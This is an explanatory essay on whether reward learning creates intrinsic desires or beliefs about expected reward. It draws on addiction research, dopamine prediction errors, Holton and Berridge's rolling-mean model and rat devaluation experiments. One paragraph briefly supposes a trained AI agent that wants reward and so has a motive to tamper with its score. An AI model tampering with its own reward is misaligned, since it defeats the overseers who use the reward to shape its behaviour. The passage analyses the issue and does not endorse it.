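# Can a Reward Signal Create Desires Directly, Without Beliefs About Expected Reward?

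## The question and the concepts it needs

Animals, people and some computer programs learn from reward. When something good follows an action, they become more likely to repeat it. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the late nineteenth century, and computer scientists have based a family of methods on it, called reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. How this learning changes the learner is less clear. A rat that presses a lever for sugar may have learned that the lever brings sugar, it may have come to want something it did not want before, or it may just press the lever. Philosophers and neuroscientists have debated these possibilities mostly in connection with addiction.

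A man who gave up cocaine a year ago, and is long past withdrawal, might pass the house where he used to buy it and want it badly enough to go in. He might want it even though he doesn't expect to enjoy it, thinks it will cost him his job and his family, and can see nothing good in it. In *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013), the philosopher Richard Holton and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge maintain that some addicts intensely want a drug that they neither like nor expect to like, and that they regard as worthless. Holton and Berridge add that fear of withdrawal explains little of this, since addicts often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and cocaine is addictive although its withdrawal symptoms are mild.

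Something in the man's history with cocaine explains why he goes in. Perhaps it left him with a false belief, so that some part of his mind still predicts pleasure, whatever he says. Perhaps it left a habit, and seeing the door triggers the old sequence of movements, just as seeing a loose shoelace triggers tying it. Or perhaps it left a desire for cocaine itself that doesn't depend on any belief about what cocaine will do for him.

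### Belief and desire

Philosophers commonly distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit", an idea that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if they don't match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. A belief is like the notes because it should change when it doesn't fit the world, while a desire is like the list because it moves the agent to make the world fit it.

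The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), ties it to action. On a crude version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, but this implies that a woman with a stutter desires to stutter. On a better version, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. If the man at the door wants cocaine in this sense, he will try another house when nobody answers, whereas a mere habit of going in would give him no reason to. Rival theories explain desire mainly in terms of pleasure or attention, and Timothy Schroeder's identifies desires with reward-based learning, but the action-based definition is enough to start with.

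Desires also differ in whether they depend on a belief about means. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else. For example, someone who wants coffee may want to grind beans because she believes she has to grind them to make it. If she finds a jar of ground coffee, she loses that belief and no longer wants to grind the beans. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something at least partly for its own sake, so it does not depend on such a belief.

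People form instrumental desires by reasoning from ends to means. The origin of intrinsic desires is harder to explain. Many people seem to want a team to win for its own sake, and nobody is born a supporter of the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey club (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Psychological hedonists would deny that this desire is intrinsic, because they hold that the only intrinsic desire is an innate one for pleasure. Anyone who accepts that such desires are intrinsic has to explain how a mind acquires them, and learning from reward is one possible explanation.

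### Four things called "reward"

The word "reward" has at least four uses in this literature, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

"Reward" can mean an object, such as sugar, cocaine or a coin in a video game, or the pleasure the object gives on arrival, which Berridge calls "liking". Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, treat liking, wanting and learning as separable components with their own brain mechanisms. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that liking gives an immediate but provisional estimate of a thing's long-run worth, which later information can cancel.

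"Reward" can also mean a signal, which is a number or a brain event that comes after the object arrives and that a learning process uses to change later behaviour. In a computer program, the designer writes the rule that produces the number. Animals have no such designer. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as one more sensation, and the brain has to turn it into a reward by some process of its own. Haas discusses this problem in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, and Juechems and Summerfield call it the paradox of reward. The process can go wrong. For example, a drug that acts directly on the brain's signalling can produce a very large signal without doing its user any good or giving him much pleasure.

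The last concept is expected value, the amount of reward that a learner expects from a situation or an action. Haas borrows an example in which an agent receives a reward when it reaches a wall. The places on the way give no reward, but they acquire a high expected value because they lead to the wall. Similarly, grinding the coffee gives no reward itself but has a high expected value because it leads to one.

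Distinguishing these four shows how uninformative the claim "addicts seek reward" is. If "reward" means the drug, the claim is trivially true. If it means pleasure, the man at the door looks like a counterexample. If it means the signal in his brain, the claim attributes to him a goal he has probably never thought of.

### Errors, stored values and two ways of choosing

Suppose that a rat has two levers. The left one delivers sugar, worth 10 units to the rat, and the right one delivers plain water, worth 2. For each lever the rat keeps a number, its stored value, and adjusts the number after each press:

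prediction error = reward received − reward expected

new stored value = old stored value + learning rate × prediction error

The learning rate in this example is one half. The left lever's stored value starts at 0, so the first sugar produces an error of 10 and raises the value to 5. The second press produces an error of 5 and raises the value to 7.5, and the third produces an error of 2.5 and raises it to 8.75. As the sugar becomes less surprising, the errors shrink and learning slows.

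A more powerful version of the rule, temporal difference learning, doesn't wait for the reward. Haas explains it with a forecast. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday she gives 60 per cent. She needn't wait for Saturday to learn something about her Monday method, because Tuesday's forecast already shows that Monday's was probably too high. In the same way the learner compares each prediction with the next one:

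prediction error = reward received now + discounted value of the new situation − value of the old situation

The discount makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Suppose a light comes on shortly before the left lever starts to work. Once the rat has learned the sequence, the light becomes a cue. It produces a positive error because the rat's prospects have just improved, and the sugar that follows produces almost no error.

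The rat also needs a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. In artificial agents the policy is usually a neural network. The rat's policy can simply be to press the lever with the higher stored value. This policy is model-free, because the rat uses its stored values and represents nothing about why the left lever is good. A model-based rat predicts the consequences of each action and compares them. Suppose each rat watches an experimenter empty the sugar dispenser. The model-based rat foresees that the left lever will deliver nothing and goes to the water at once. The model-free rat still has a stored value of 8.75 for the left lever and 2 for the right. It presses the left lever three more times, as the value drops to about 4.4, then 2.2, then 1.1, before it switches.

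Haas notes that researchers often associate model-free learning with habit and model-based choice with goals. This convenient association shouldn't settle the philosophical question in advance, because the arithmetic is the same whether the 8.75 is a crude belief about how much reward the lever will bring or the strength of a desire.

### Dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells use to influence others, and it plays a part in movement, motivation and learning. The dopamine cells most relevant to reward sit in the midbrain and send fibres to the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts the 1997 finding that made these cells famous. Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaque monkeys behaved much like the error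 term in temporal difference learning. The neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward, did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come.

*Updating dopamine reward signals*, a review of such recordings, reports that the responses begin less than a tenth of a second after the reward and last less than a fifth of a second. A strong positive response can triple the firing rate. In a negative response, the rate can't fall far because the neurons fire only three to five times a second at rest, but almost all of them pause together.

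Recordings show only that dopamine activity correlates with the error. Better evidence that dopamine has a causal role comes from an effect called blocking. Once an animal has fully learned that one cue predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a second cue added alongside the first, even though food follows both. Learning requires the reward to be surprising, not just close in time to the cue. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially stimulated rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the added cue. The stimulation seems to have substituted for the missing surprise.

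Several findings challenge the theory. Many dopamine neurons don't behave like error signals, and dopamine contributes to some learning that involves no reward. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, challenge the more basic assumption that more pairings of cue and reward in a given time produce more learning. They trained thirsty mice to associate a tone with sugar water. The mice needed about 94 pairings before they began to lick at the tone when trials were 60 seconds apart, but only about 9 when trials were 600 seconds apart. Total training time was about the same, so the extra pairings didn't speed up learning. In their model, the brain looks back from each reward to identify the cues that preceded it. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to rework the standard theory heavily or to abandon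 it.

That dispute is about what dopamine encodes, and it leaves open what kind of state dopamine produces. Holton and Berridge disagree with the usual reading on this second question. They accept that the error formula may describe the signal well, but deny that the signal has to produce a prediction.

### Two accounts, three questions

On the belief account, reward signals create beliefs or predictions about reward, and these combine with an existing desire for reward or pleasure to produce instrumental desires for whatever seems to bring it. On the direct account, reward signals create intrinsic desires for particular things without first creating beliefs about reward.

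Both accounts can explain why the man at the door goes in. On the belief account, cocaine drives up his dopamine and produces a huge prediction error, as though the drug had been far better than expected. His "memory" of the pleasure comes to exceed any pleasure he had, and he goes in because at some level he still expects it. On the direct account, the same surge left him disposed to want cocaine when something reminds him of it, even if he expects nothing from it. Berridge calls motivation that cues trigger in this way incentive salience, or "wanting". He normally keeps the quotation marks to distinguish the term from the everyday word, but he and Holton omit them in their joint chapter, following Holton's preference, as they explain in a footnote.

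The disagreement contains three questions, and an answer to one doesn't settle the others.

1. Can a reward signal create the motivating state without creating a belief about reward first?
2. Does the state survive when the learner believes that acting on it is bad or pointless?
3. Is the state a desire for a particular outcome, or only a tendency to respond in a certain way?

A yes to the second question is weaker evidence for a yes to the first than it seems, although addicts who want what they think worthless do make the direct account attractive. A miser may have wanted money at first only for what it buys, and gone on wanting it after he stopped caring about buying anything. His desire outlasts the belief that produced it. Beliefs can also persist against better knowledge. Two lines in an optical illusion go on looking unequal to someone who has measured them, and a low-level prediction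 of pleasure might persist in a similar way. The third question is needed because a habit could easily get a yes to the first two. Signals might produce the habit without any belief, and it might continue despite every argument against it, without there being anything the creature wanted. The direct account is right only if the answers to the first and third questions are yes, and it predicts a yes to the second.

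The same distinction matters for artificial agents, because the two accounts predict different behaviour when an agent learns new facts about its reward. Suppose a program trained with rewards for collecting coins learns that coins no longer score. It should stop if it collected them as a means to reward, but carry on if training gave it something like an intrinsic desire for coins. An agent that wants reward would also have a motive to tamper with its score if it learned that it could, whereas an agent that wants coins would not. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, takes a position close to the direct account on this point. It argues that reward shapes the internal workings of a trained network, and that such agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

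## Holton and Berridge's model of direct desire formation

Before they turn to brains, Holton and Berridge approach the direct account by asking what kind of wanting system would suit a creature whose tastes have to change with experience. A koala hardly needs such a system, because it eats the leaves of four plant species and can be born with its tastes. Rats and people eat whatever is around, and that changes, so they have to acquire most of their tastes.

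Suppose that such a creature can register, each time it samples a food, how good the food is for it. It might do this mostly through pleasure, although Holton and Berridge think that pleasure isn't always involved. The creature then needs to eat more of the good foods and less of the bad ones, and there are at least three ways to build a creature that does this.

### Retrying, believing and wanting

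The simplest creature would taste everything it came across and keep eating whatever tasted good. This would work, but the creature would never learn to avoid a bitter berry it had already tasted.

A cleverer creature would form beliefs about which foods were good and combine them with a general desire to eat good food. If it believed that strawberries were good, it would want them as a means to satisfying that general desire. This is a simple example of the belief account, in which the desires formed are instrumental.

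Holton and Berridge favour a design in which desires form without beliefs about what is good for the creature. The creature samples strawberries, they do it good, and it comes to want them. It doesn't need to believe that strawberries are good for it, or to have a general desire for good things from which to derive a desire for strawberries. Holton and Berridge say that this could be simpler to implement than a system based on beliefs, and in some ways more robust. They don't explain why it would be more robust, but one reason may be that bad reasoning couldn't put the creature off its food. The same independence from reasoning is harmful when the creature samples cocaine instead of food.

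### The rolling mean

Some strawberries are delicious and others taste of nothing, so one sample is a poor guide. The creature should match its desire for strawberries to their average goodness. It could store the value of every strawberry it has eaten, add them up and divide, but that takes a lot of memory. It is much easier to keep only the current mean and the number of samples so far, n, and to correct the mean after each new sample:

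new mean = old mean + (new sample − old mean) / (n + 1)

This gives exactly the ordinary average. The old samples add up to n times the old mean. Adding the new sample and dividing by n + 1 gives the new mean, and rearranging the result gives the formula above.

Suppose the creature has eaten four strawberries worth 4, 6, 5 and 5, for a mean of 5. The fifth strawberry is worth 10, which exceeds the old mean by 5. Dividing this difference by the five samples gives a correction of 1, so the new mean is 6. Adding up all five values and dividing by five gives the same result.

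The formula is a version of the prediction-error rule that the rat with two levers followed, but its learning rate shrinks with each sample. The rat's rate stayed at one half, which would have raised the value from 5 to 7.5 at the fifth strawberry. Here the rate is one fifth at the fifth sample and one hundredth at the hundredth. A shrinking rate suits a food whose quality varies around a steady average, but is less suitable when the quality changes permanently. If the creature had eaten 99 strawberries with a mean value of 5, and all later ones were worth 10, the first of these would raise the mean by only 0.05. Holton and Berridge admit that their creature is a little slow to respond to lasting changes.

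Like the rat's stored values, the mean could be either a prediction or the strength of a desire. Holton and Berridge claim only that the rule can form desires without forming beliefs first.

### Two systems and two signals

Holton and Berridge's model has two systems. The desire formation system recognises the food, retrieves the old mean and the count, registers how good the new sample is, and computes the correction. It then sends a signal equal to the correction, called the A-signal, to the consumption system, which controls what the creature eats. For the fifth strawberry, the A-signal is 1.

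It may seem odd to send the correction and not the mean, which is what the creature's desire is supposed to match. But the consumption system already has a setting for strawberries, and if it simply adds each A-signal to that setting it will arrive at the mean anyway:

| Strawberry | Goodness | A-signal | Setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
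| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 6 |

The A-signal doesn't identify the food either, which makes the system considerably simpler. The consumption system must already recognise foods to respond differently to strawberries and nettles, so it can attach each A-signal to whatever food it identifies the creature as eating at that moment.

Holton and Berridge call this setting a dispositional desire, a standing readiness to want strawberries. When the creature encounters a strawberry, its consumption system sends out a B-signal whose strength depends on the setting, and the creature has an occurrent desire, meaning that it wants the strawberry now. Holton and Berridge leave open whether the B-signal is the occurrent desire or only causes it. They also point out that their dispositional desires are unusual by philosophers' standards. Someone who wants to see the Pyramids can act on that desire by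 looking up flights, without a picture of a pyramid to prompt her. The creature's dispositional desire does not motivate it until a cue appears, so it is closer to a disposition to have a desire.

Computer scientists call this arrangement an actor-critic model because one part acts and the other evaluates the results. Holton and Berridge don't rule out that a single signal could do both jobs, but appetite is their best reason for keeping two signals.

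Suppose the creature has had plenty of sugar but is short of water, and it tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be sweet and dry. It should stop eating and look for water, but it should also learn from the fruit, since next week it may be short of sugar. Two signals make this possible. The A-signal sets a strong dispositional desire for the fruit, while the creature's lack of appetite for sugar blocks the B-signal, so it feels no desire for the fruit now. When it runs short of sugar and sees the fruit again, the B-signal is no longer blocked, and it feels the desire. If one signal did both jobs, it is hard to see how the creature could acquire the disposition without also wanting the fruit immediately.

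So how strongly a creature wants something can change overnight, without it sampling anything in between. Berridge (2012), in *From prediction error to incentive salience*, complains that most computational models of reward deal only with learning, although motivation controls behaviour more directly and depends on more than learning.

Raising the setting from 5 to 6 after the wonderful fifth strawberry is right for future strawberries, since most of them won't be so good. But the increase is too small for the present, when the creature should eat as much of this plant as it can before moving on. The creature therefore needs a large, brief surge of desire as well as the small, lasting increase. Holton and Berridge suggest that a strong A-signal temporarily makes the B-signal more effective, which they call the "accelerator". In a simple version, the setting might jump to 9 and settle back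 to 6 a little later.

The accelerator would explain why people who take one peanut at a party then take many more. Holton and Berridge cite an experiment in which people already full of sandwiches ate more pizza after a small taste of pizza, and more ice cream after a small taste of ice cream. Laboratory animals that have stopped working for a reward often start again after a free sample.

### Dopamine and glutamate

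Holton and Berridge identify the A-signal with dopamine. Their main evidence comes from rats given amphetamine, which increases dopamine release. The drug made the rats respond more strongly to a sound they associated with sugar, and earlier injections still had this effect after ten days without the drug. On this basis, Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, give dopamine two roles. In its "formation role" it sets up a lasting disposition to want a food, and in its "triggering role" it helps produce the desire of the moment.

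Holton and Berridge propose that the B-signal consists of brief bursts of glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, which reach the nucleus accumbens from the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala, the thalamus and the hippocampus. This is a much weaker proposal, and they call the evidence for it "far from overwhelming". Glutamate and dopamine are known to interact in the nucleus accumbens, and the accelerator requires some interaction of that kind, but the same fact could support many other theories. Holton and Berridge say they don't want to be tied to the details.

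In the well-known monkey recordings, dopamine neurons fired at a cue that predicted reward, before the monkey had tasted anything. The rolling mean doesn't predict this, because it produces an A-signal only when the creature samples something. Holton and Berridge suggest in a footnote that the burst of dopamine at the cue amplifies the glutamate signal that the cue has triggered. This is consistent with the accelerator, but it blurs the distinction between dopamine forming the desire and glutamate triggering it. They concede that glutamate alone can't be called the cause of an occurrent desire if the desire requires both chemicals.

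### How a drug exploits the design

The design's weak point is that the A-signal doesn't identify its cause. The consumption system attaches the signal to whatever the creature is consuming when it arrives, whether or not that thing benefited the creature. This hardly matters with ordinary food, since the strawberry in the creature's mouth is nearly always what caused the signal. But a drug can raise dopamine by acting directly on the brain's chemistry, which Dill and Holton compare to making someone see stars by hitting him on the head. Cocaine, for instance, slows the reabsorption of dopamine.

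Holton and Berridge describe the effect as an artificial boost to the A-signal and put no numbers on it, but extending the strawberry arithmetic shows how much it could strengthen a desire. Suppose a dose of some drug is worth 2 to the creature but also chemically adds 10 to the A-signal. The first dose sends a signal of 12. At the second dose the true correction is 0, since the drug's worth hasn't changed, but the chemical boost still adds 10, so the setting rises to 22. After the third dose it is 32. Meanwhile, the mean in the desire formation system correctly stays at 2. The consumption system never receives the mean, so nothing in the design exposes the discrepancy. This economy made the design attractive, but it also leaves it open to a drug that boosts the signal itself. A real brain must have some ceiling on the setting, and a drug that instead inflated the registered value of the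 sample would inflate the mean too, so the boost would eventually stop adding to the desire.

The result is a desire that no benefit justifies. Many things can trigger it, because the consumption system works by association and the pipe, the street and the dealer's house were present when the signal arrived. Animals can even come to want the cue itself. Pigeons peck at a piece of plastic that lights up before food or water arrives, using an eating peck if the light precedes food and a drinking peck if it precedes water. Holton and Berridge see the same kind of behaviour in some cocaine addicts, who scrabble after white specks that turn out to be sugar grains or pebbles.

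The rule also suggests why a year without cocaine did so little to reduce the man's desire when he was outside the house where he used to buy it. The rule changes a setting only when the creature takes another sample, and he took none that year, so nothing lowered the setting. Dill and Holton say that a desire fades in time if nothing reinforces it, but that one created by an addictive drug may last for much of a rat's life. The rolling mean has no term for this fading, so it is an addition to the model.

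Some cravings form without this fault. As far as Dill and Holton know, sugar doesn't act directly on the dopamine system, yet about 90 per cent of rats choose it over cocaine when offered both. People crave sugar, gambling and daytime television while believing they would be better off without them. In these cases the desire formation system has worked properly, because these things did give pleasure, at least at first. Once formed, the desires for gambling and cocaine both persist against the person's judgement, but the desire for a drug gets its strength in a different way.

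Holton and Berridge conclude that, on this model, an intrinsic desire can in a sense be irrational. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible, since an intrinsic desire doesn't rest on any belief that could be mistaken. The system's function is to make the creature want what has benefited it, but in substance addiction it malfunctions and makes the creature want something regardless of benefit.

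### The argument, premise by premise

The argument of the chapter can be set out as follows.

1. A creature with changeable tastes needs some way to turn its experience of foods into motivation to eat them.
2. A system that adjusts dispositional desires by the rolling-mean rule can do this without first forming beliefs about which foods are good.
3. Human brains contain a system of roughly this kind, and dopamine is its A-signal.
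4. Addictive drugs raise dopamine out of proportion to any pleasure or benefit they bring.
5. The system attaches the resulting desire to the drug and to the cues around it.
6. So taking the drug creates a strong intrinsic desire for it, which the drug's benefits don't justify and which cues can trigger.
7. Because this desire doesn't derive from a belief, the belief that the drug is harmful or unpleasant doesn't remove it.

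Premises 1 and 2 are about design, and they are easy to accept. The strawberry example shows that such a creature is possible. The creature is also simple, since it stores only three numbers for each food, two in one system and one in the other. But this is weak evidence that any animal works this way, because a creature that used the same numbers as crude predictions of goodness, and ate whatever had the highest one, would be about as simple to build. Holton and Berridge use the design to explain a mechanism that they think the evidence supports independently, and they insist that they are not telling an evolutionary "just-so story".

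Step 7 is open to doubt because a desire can be intrinsic without being insulated from belief, although Holton and Berridge write as though the insulation followed. Dill and Holton describe a class of "cognitive desires" that disappear along with the reasons for them, and they say that these need not be instrumental. For example, someone might want a favourite company's new device until reviewers call it clunky and badly made, and then lose the desire without any struggle. Moreover, in Holton and Berridge's model, appetite can block the B-signal. A creature could usefully have a similar block triggered by beliefs, so that it formed its desires directly but stopped wanting anything it believed to be poisonous.

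The model establishes the narrower claim that losing the belief about means automatically removes an instrumental desire, while a change of belief removes a directly formed desire only if some further mechanism connects the two. Whether people have such a mechanism, and how strong it is, is a question about brains. The case of an addict who wants a drug he thinks worthless suggests that the mechanism is weak at best, provided that he really no longer expects pleasure from the drug.

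Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that addicts have very strong desires. Noggle (2016) objects that this would explain their apparent compulsion only if the desires were irresistible. Holton and Berridge deny that they are, because they think people can use self-control to resist a craving.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. To support it, an experiment has to change how much an animal wants something without changing its expectations about that thing. Berridge (2023) claims that laboratory work has gone further, showing that incentive salience can create desires for outcomes that the animal remembers as bad and predicts will be bad.

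## Habit, prediction or desire: how to tell them apart

Researchers can't test whether wanting is separate from expecting until they have a way to tell the two states apart, and the mathematics doesn't provide one. Holton and Berridge admit that their rolling-mean rule is at the core of most reinforcement learning methods, and that a creature could certainly use it to acquire beliefs. Their A-signal is what computer scientists call the error signal. An opponent can therefore accept every equation in the model and still insist that it describes a creature learning what to expect.

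### A drug error that learning cannot cancel

The neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), used a rule of this kind to model addiction as a fault in prediction. His agent keeps a stored value for each situation, which Redish defines as the reward that the agent can expect from there on. With food, learning stops once the value matches the true reward. But cocaine raises dopamine however well the agent has predicted it, and Redish calls this extra dopamine D. Leaving out the discount for delay, his rule is:

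prediction error = reward + value of the new situation − value of the old situation + D, but never less than D

Because the error can't fall below D, every dose raises the stored value of the situation that led to it, even when the drug was no better than the agent expected. If the drug merely added D to the reward, the agent would learn to expect the extra D, and the error would disappear as usual.

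In Redish's simulations, a dose brought an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025. The table applies these figures to a simple case in which the drug comes immediately, nothing follows it, and the learning rate is one half. The food also brings a reward of 1, but no D.

| Times taken | Stored value of the food | Stored value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
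| 100 | 1.00 | 2.18 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 7.18 |

The two columns hardly differ at first. From the seventh dose on, the error stays at 0.025 and each dose adds 0.0125 to the drug's value. Redish's agent chooses between options in proportion to their values. If the alternative were a better food worth 2, the agent would take the drug about a third of the time after ten doses, half the time after 100 and nearly four-fifths of the time after 500.

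The model also reproduces addicts' weak response to prices. As the cost rose in the simulations, the agent cut its drug use about half as steeply as its use of natural rewards. Redish doubts that real values rise forever, because the brain compensates for repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the agent behaved in much the same way.

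There is some evidence for his main assumption. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reviews recordings in which the dopamine response to cocaine, unlike the response to food, persists after the animal has learned the task well. But injected cocaine produces a delayed and long-lasting series of dopamine surges rather than the model's single sharp signal. Keiflin and Janak also object that the model treats every dose as identical, although repeated use changes how the brain responds.

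But these recordings are evidence about the error, not about the state it changes. Redish calls the stored value expected reward, and Ahmed's (2004) commentary on the model is titled *Addiction as compulsive reward prediction*. Yet the strawberry-eating creature's setting for a drug also rose by a fixed amount with every dose, and that setting was the strength of a desire.

Holton and Berridge's creature still has an accurate mean for the drug, whereas Redish's agent has only an inflated prediction. Some addicts know how little the drug gives them, which may seem to favor the direct account, but a defender of the belief account can add a second, explicit belief that contradicts the stored prediction.

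Many people who work with such models call them "model-free" and would say that a stored prediction is too crude to count as a belief. In a footnote, Holton and Berridge reply that if the word "prediction" is appropriate, there must be beliefs, even if they are partial, local or implicit. If it isn't appropriate, the stored number either only makes a response more likely, which makes the theory a habit theory, or is a desire.

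### Could it be neither, or both?

Holton and Berridge assume in their reply that a stored value has to be a belief, a desire or part of a habit. Their own model makes this doubtful. The desire formation system subtracts its mean from each new sample, and in the standard theory the number subtracted is a prediction. If every number used this way is a belief, their creature has beliefs about how good strawberries are, and its desires depend on those beliefs.

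They could answer that the creature uses the mean only to compute a correction, and that no general desire for good food combines with it to produce a desire for strawberries. This seems reasonable. But they would then be conceding that a number can serve as a prediction in the formula without being a belief, and Redish could say the same about his number.

A stored value could also be both a belief and a desire. McClure, Daw and Montague, in *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (2003), come close to this view when they identify incentive salience with expected future reward. In their model, one error signal both corrects stored values and makes the agent more likely to take whatever action it is considering. Redish partly agrees, saying that the value in his model is more like wanting than liking.

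McClure and colleagues applied their model to an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp, in which rats ran along an alley for sugar water. When the experimenters suppressed the rats' dopamine, the rats ran much more slowly but drank a normal amount if someone moved them to the bottle. In the model, suppressing dopamine means subtracting a constant from the error signal. The simulated rat then takes longer to accept each step towards the sugar, so it slows down as the real rats did.

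The model also accounts for why rats on a low dose of a dopamine blocker ran normally at first but slowed down over repeated runs, much as rats do when there is no longer food at the end. According to McClure and colleagues, the dose was too weak to slow the rats directly but strong enough to reduce their stored values with each run.

This explanation works only because the model separates predicting a reward from being moved to act. A strong dose immediately reduces the readiness to act but leaves the stored values intact at first, so for a while the simulated rat predicts as much sugar as before but is less inclined to go and get it. If the prediction and the inclination can vary separately, there is little reason to call them one state.

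### Four tests

A better method is to look at what changes a state and how that state combines with the creature's beliefs. Four kinds of experiment are useful here.

In a devaluation test, an experimenter makes the outcome bad after training, for example by making a rat ill after it eats the food, and then sees whether the rat still works for it. The experimenter gives no food during the test, because a rat that got the bad food each time it responded could learn from that to stop. In an omission test, the experimenter reverses the rule so that the food comes only if the animal doesn't perform the trained action. An experimenter can also block the usual action while leaving another route open, or let the agent learn that something else now brings the reward.

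| Test | Habit | Belief account | Direct account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome becomes bad | Carries on | Stops once it believes that the outcome is bad | Carries on until something changes the desire itself, such as a new taste |
| The action now prevents the outcome | Carries on | Stops once it learns this | Stops once it learns this |
| The usual action is blocked, but a new means is open | Doesn't use the new means | Uses the new means | Uses the new means |
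| The agent learns that something else now brings the reward | Carries on | Switches to the new thing | Keeps pursuing the old thing |

No single row identifies a direct desire, because a habit can also persist after bad news about the outcome, and an instrumental desire also makes an agent resourceful. The telling pattern is both together, as when the man outside the house knows that cocaine will bring him nothing he values, but goes to another dealer when nobody answers. Habit can't explain this, and the belief account can explain it only if some part of him still predicts a reward.

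A defender of the belief account will probably say that the prediction might persist as the optical illusion does, and respond only to another dose. But the less the prediction responds to other evidence, the more it behaves like a direct desire. In the extreme case, the table entries for the two accounts would be identical. The one remaining difference would be that if the general desire for reward or pleasure weakened, every instrumental desire that depended on it should weaken too, while a direct desire for cocaine should not.

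On the direct account, a rat in an omission test should stop pressing the lever once it learns that pressing prevents food. If it wants food for its own sake, that desire and its belief about the lever together give it a reason not to press. Continued pressing is easily mistaken for a desire that no belief can affect, but a rat that has learned the rule and presses anyway is not acting on a desire for food combined with a belief about means. It may have a habit, or the cue may attract it regardless of the consequences. Pigeons that keep pecking a lit disc when their pecks cancel the food are therefore a difficult case for the direct account.

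Holton and Berridge think that animals can come to want the cue itself. If a bird wants the lit disc, it gets what it wants by pecking, even though it loses the food. But a bird that wants the disc should also find another way to it if someone blocks its usual approach. If it can only peck at what is in front of it, its behaviour gives no evidence that it wants anything.

This also exposes a gap in Holton and Berridge's model, in which a creature meets a strawberry, recognises it and wants it. The model doesn't include beliefs about how to get strawberries that are out of sight. Without such beliefs, the creature's setting for strawberries could be just a tendency to approach them. To count as a desire for an outcome, the setting has to make the creature use whatever it knows about finding strawberries.

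### Rats that had to taste the sugar again

Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their co-workers used devaluation tests to find out what rats know about the food they work for. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) recounts the early results. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then repeatedly let the rats eat pellets and made them ill with injections of lithium chloride. When the rats could press the lever again, with no pellets available, they pressed less than rats that had been made ill at other times, so their lever-pressing was not just a habit.

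Those rats had eaten the pellets several times while becoming averse to them. To find out whether this mattered, Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sugar water in a single session and made them ill once, straight afterwards. In the test, only the rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness pressed less.

Robert Rescorla then got a different result. His rats cut back on an action after a single illness, without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected the apparatus was responsible. In their earlier experiments, a rat had to press the lever and then push a flap to reach the sugar. Rescorla's boxes had no flap, so the lever or chain was the last step before the food.

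To test this, they made thirsty rats perform two actions in order, pressing a lever and pulling a chain, to get sugar water. Half the rats had to pull the chain first. In one experiment, eight rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, right after their only session with sugar. Another eight received it six hours later, too late for them to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats made ill right after the session performed the last action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

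In the other experiment, all sixteen rats received the injection immediately. The next day, the experimenters removed the lever and chain and gave eight rats thirty small servings of sugar water and the other eight plain water. The day after that, in a test without sugar, the rats that had tasted sugar a second time performed the first action less often than the others. The two groups did not differ on the last action. When sugar later became available again, both groups were equally averse to it, so a stronger aversion from the second tasting does not explain the difference in the first action.

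The effect doesn't depend on illness. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, trained 32 thirsty rats to press for a flavoured drink, then tested half of them after letting them drink as much water as they liked. Among these, the rats that had tried the flavoured drink before training while not thirsty pressed only 40 per cent as often as in their last training session. Those that had tried it only when thirsty pressed 107 per cent as often, no less than the rats that were still thirsty when tested. Losing their thirst didn't make them press less, because they had never found out what the drink was like when they weren't thirsty.

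In a further experiment, Lopez and colleagues gave 36 rats two actions that earned different drinks. The rats cut back selectively on the action that had earned the drink they had tried when not thirsty, so they must have known which action brought which drink. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found the same need for prior experience in hungry rats that worked for food pellets (*Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, 1995).

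These results rule out habit as the explanation of the rats' pressing. The second tasting took place with the lever and chain out of reach, so it can't have weakened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. The results also rule out the simplest kind of model-free learner, which stores a value for each action and can revise that value only by performing the action again. The rats combined a stored value for the sugar with knowledge of how to get it. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that theories combining value and knowledge in this way can capture the everyday psychology of belief and desire.

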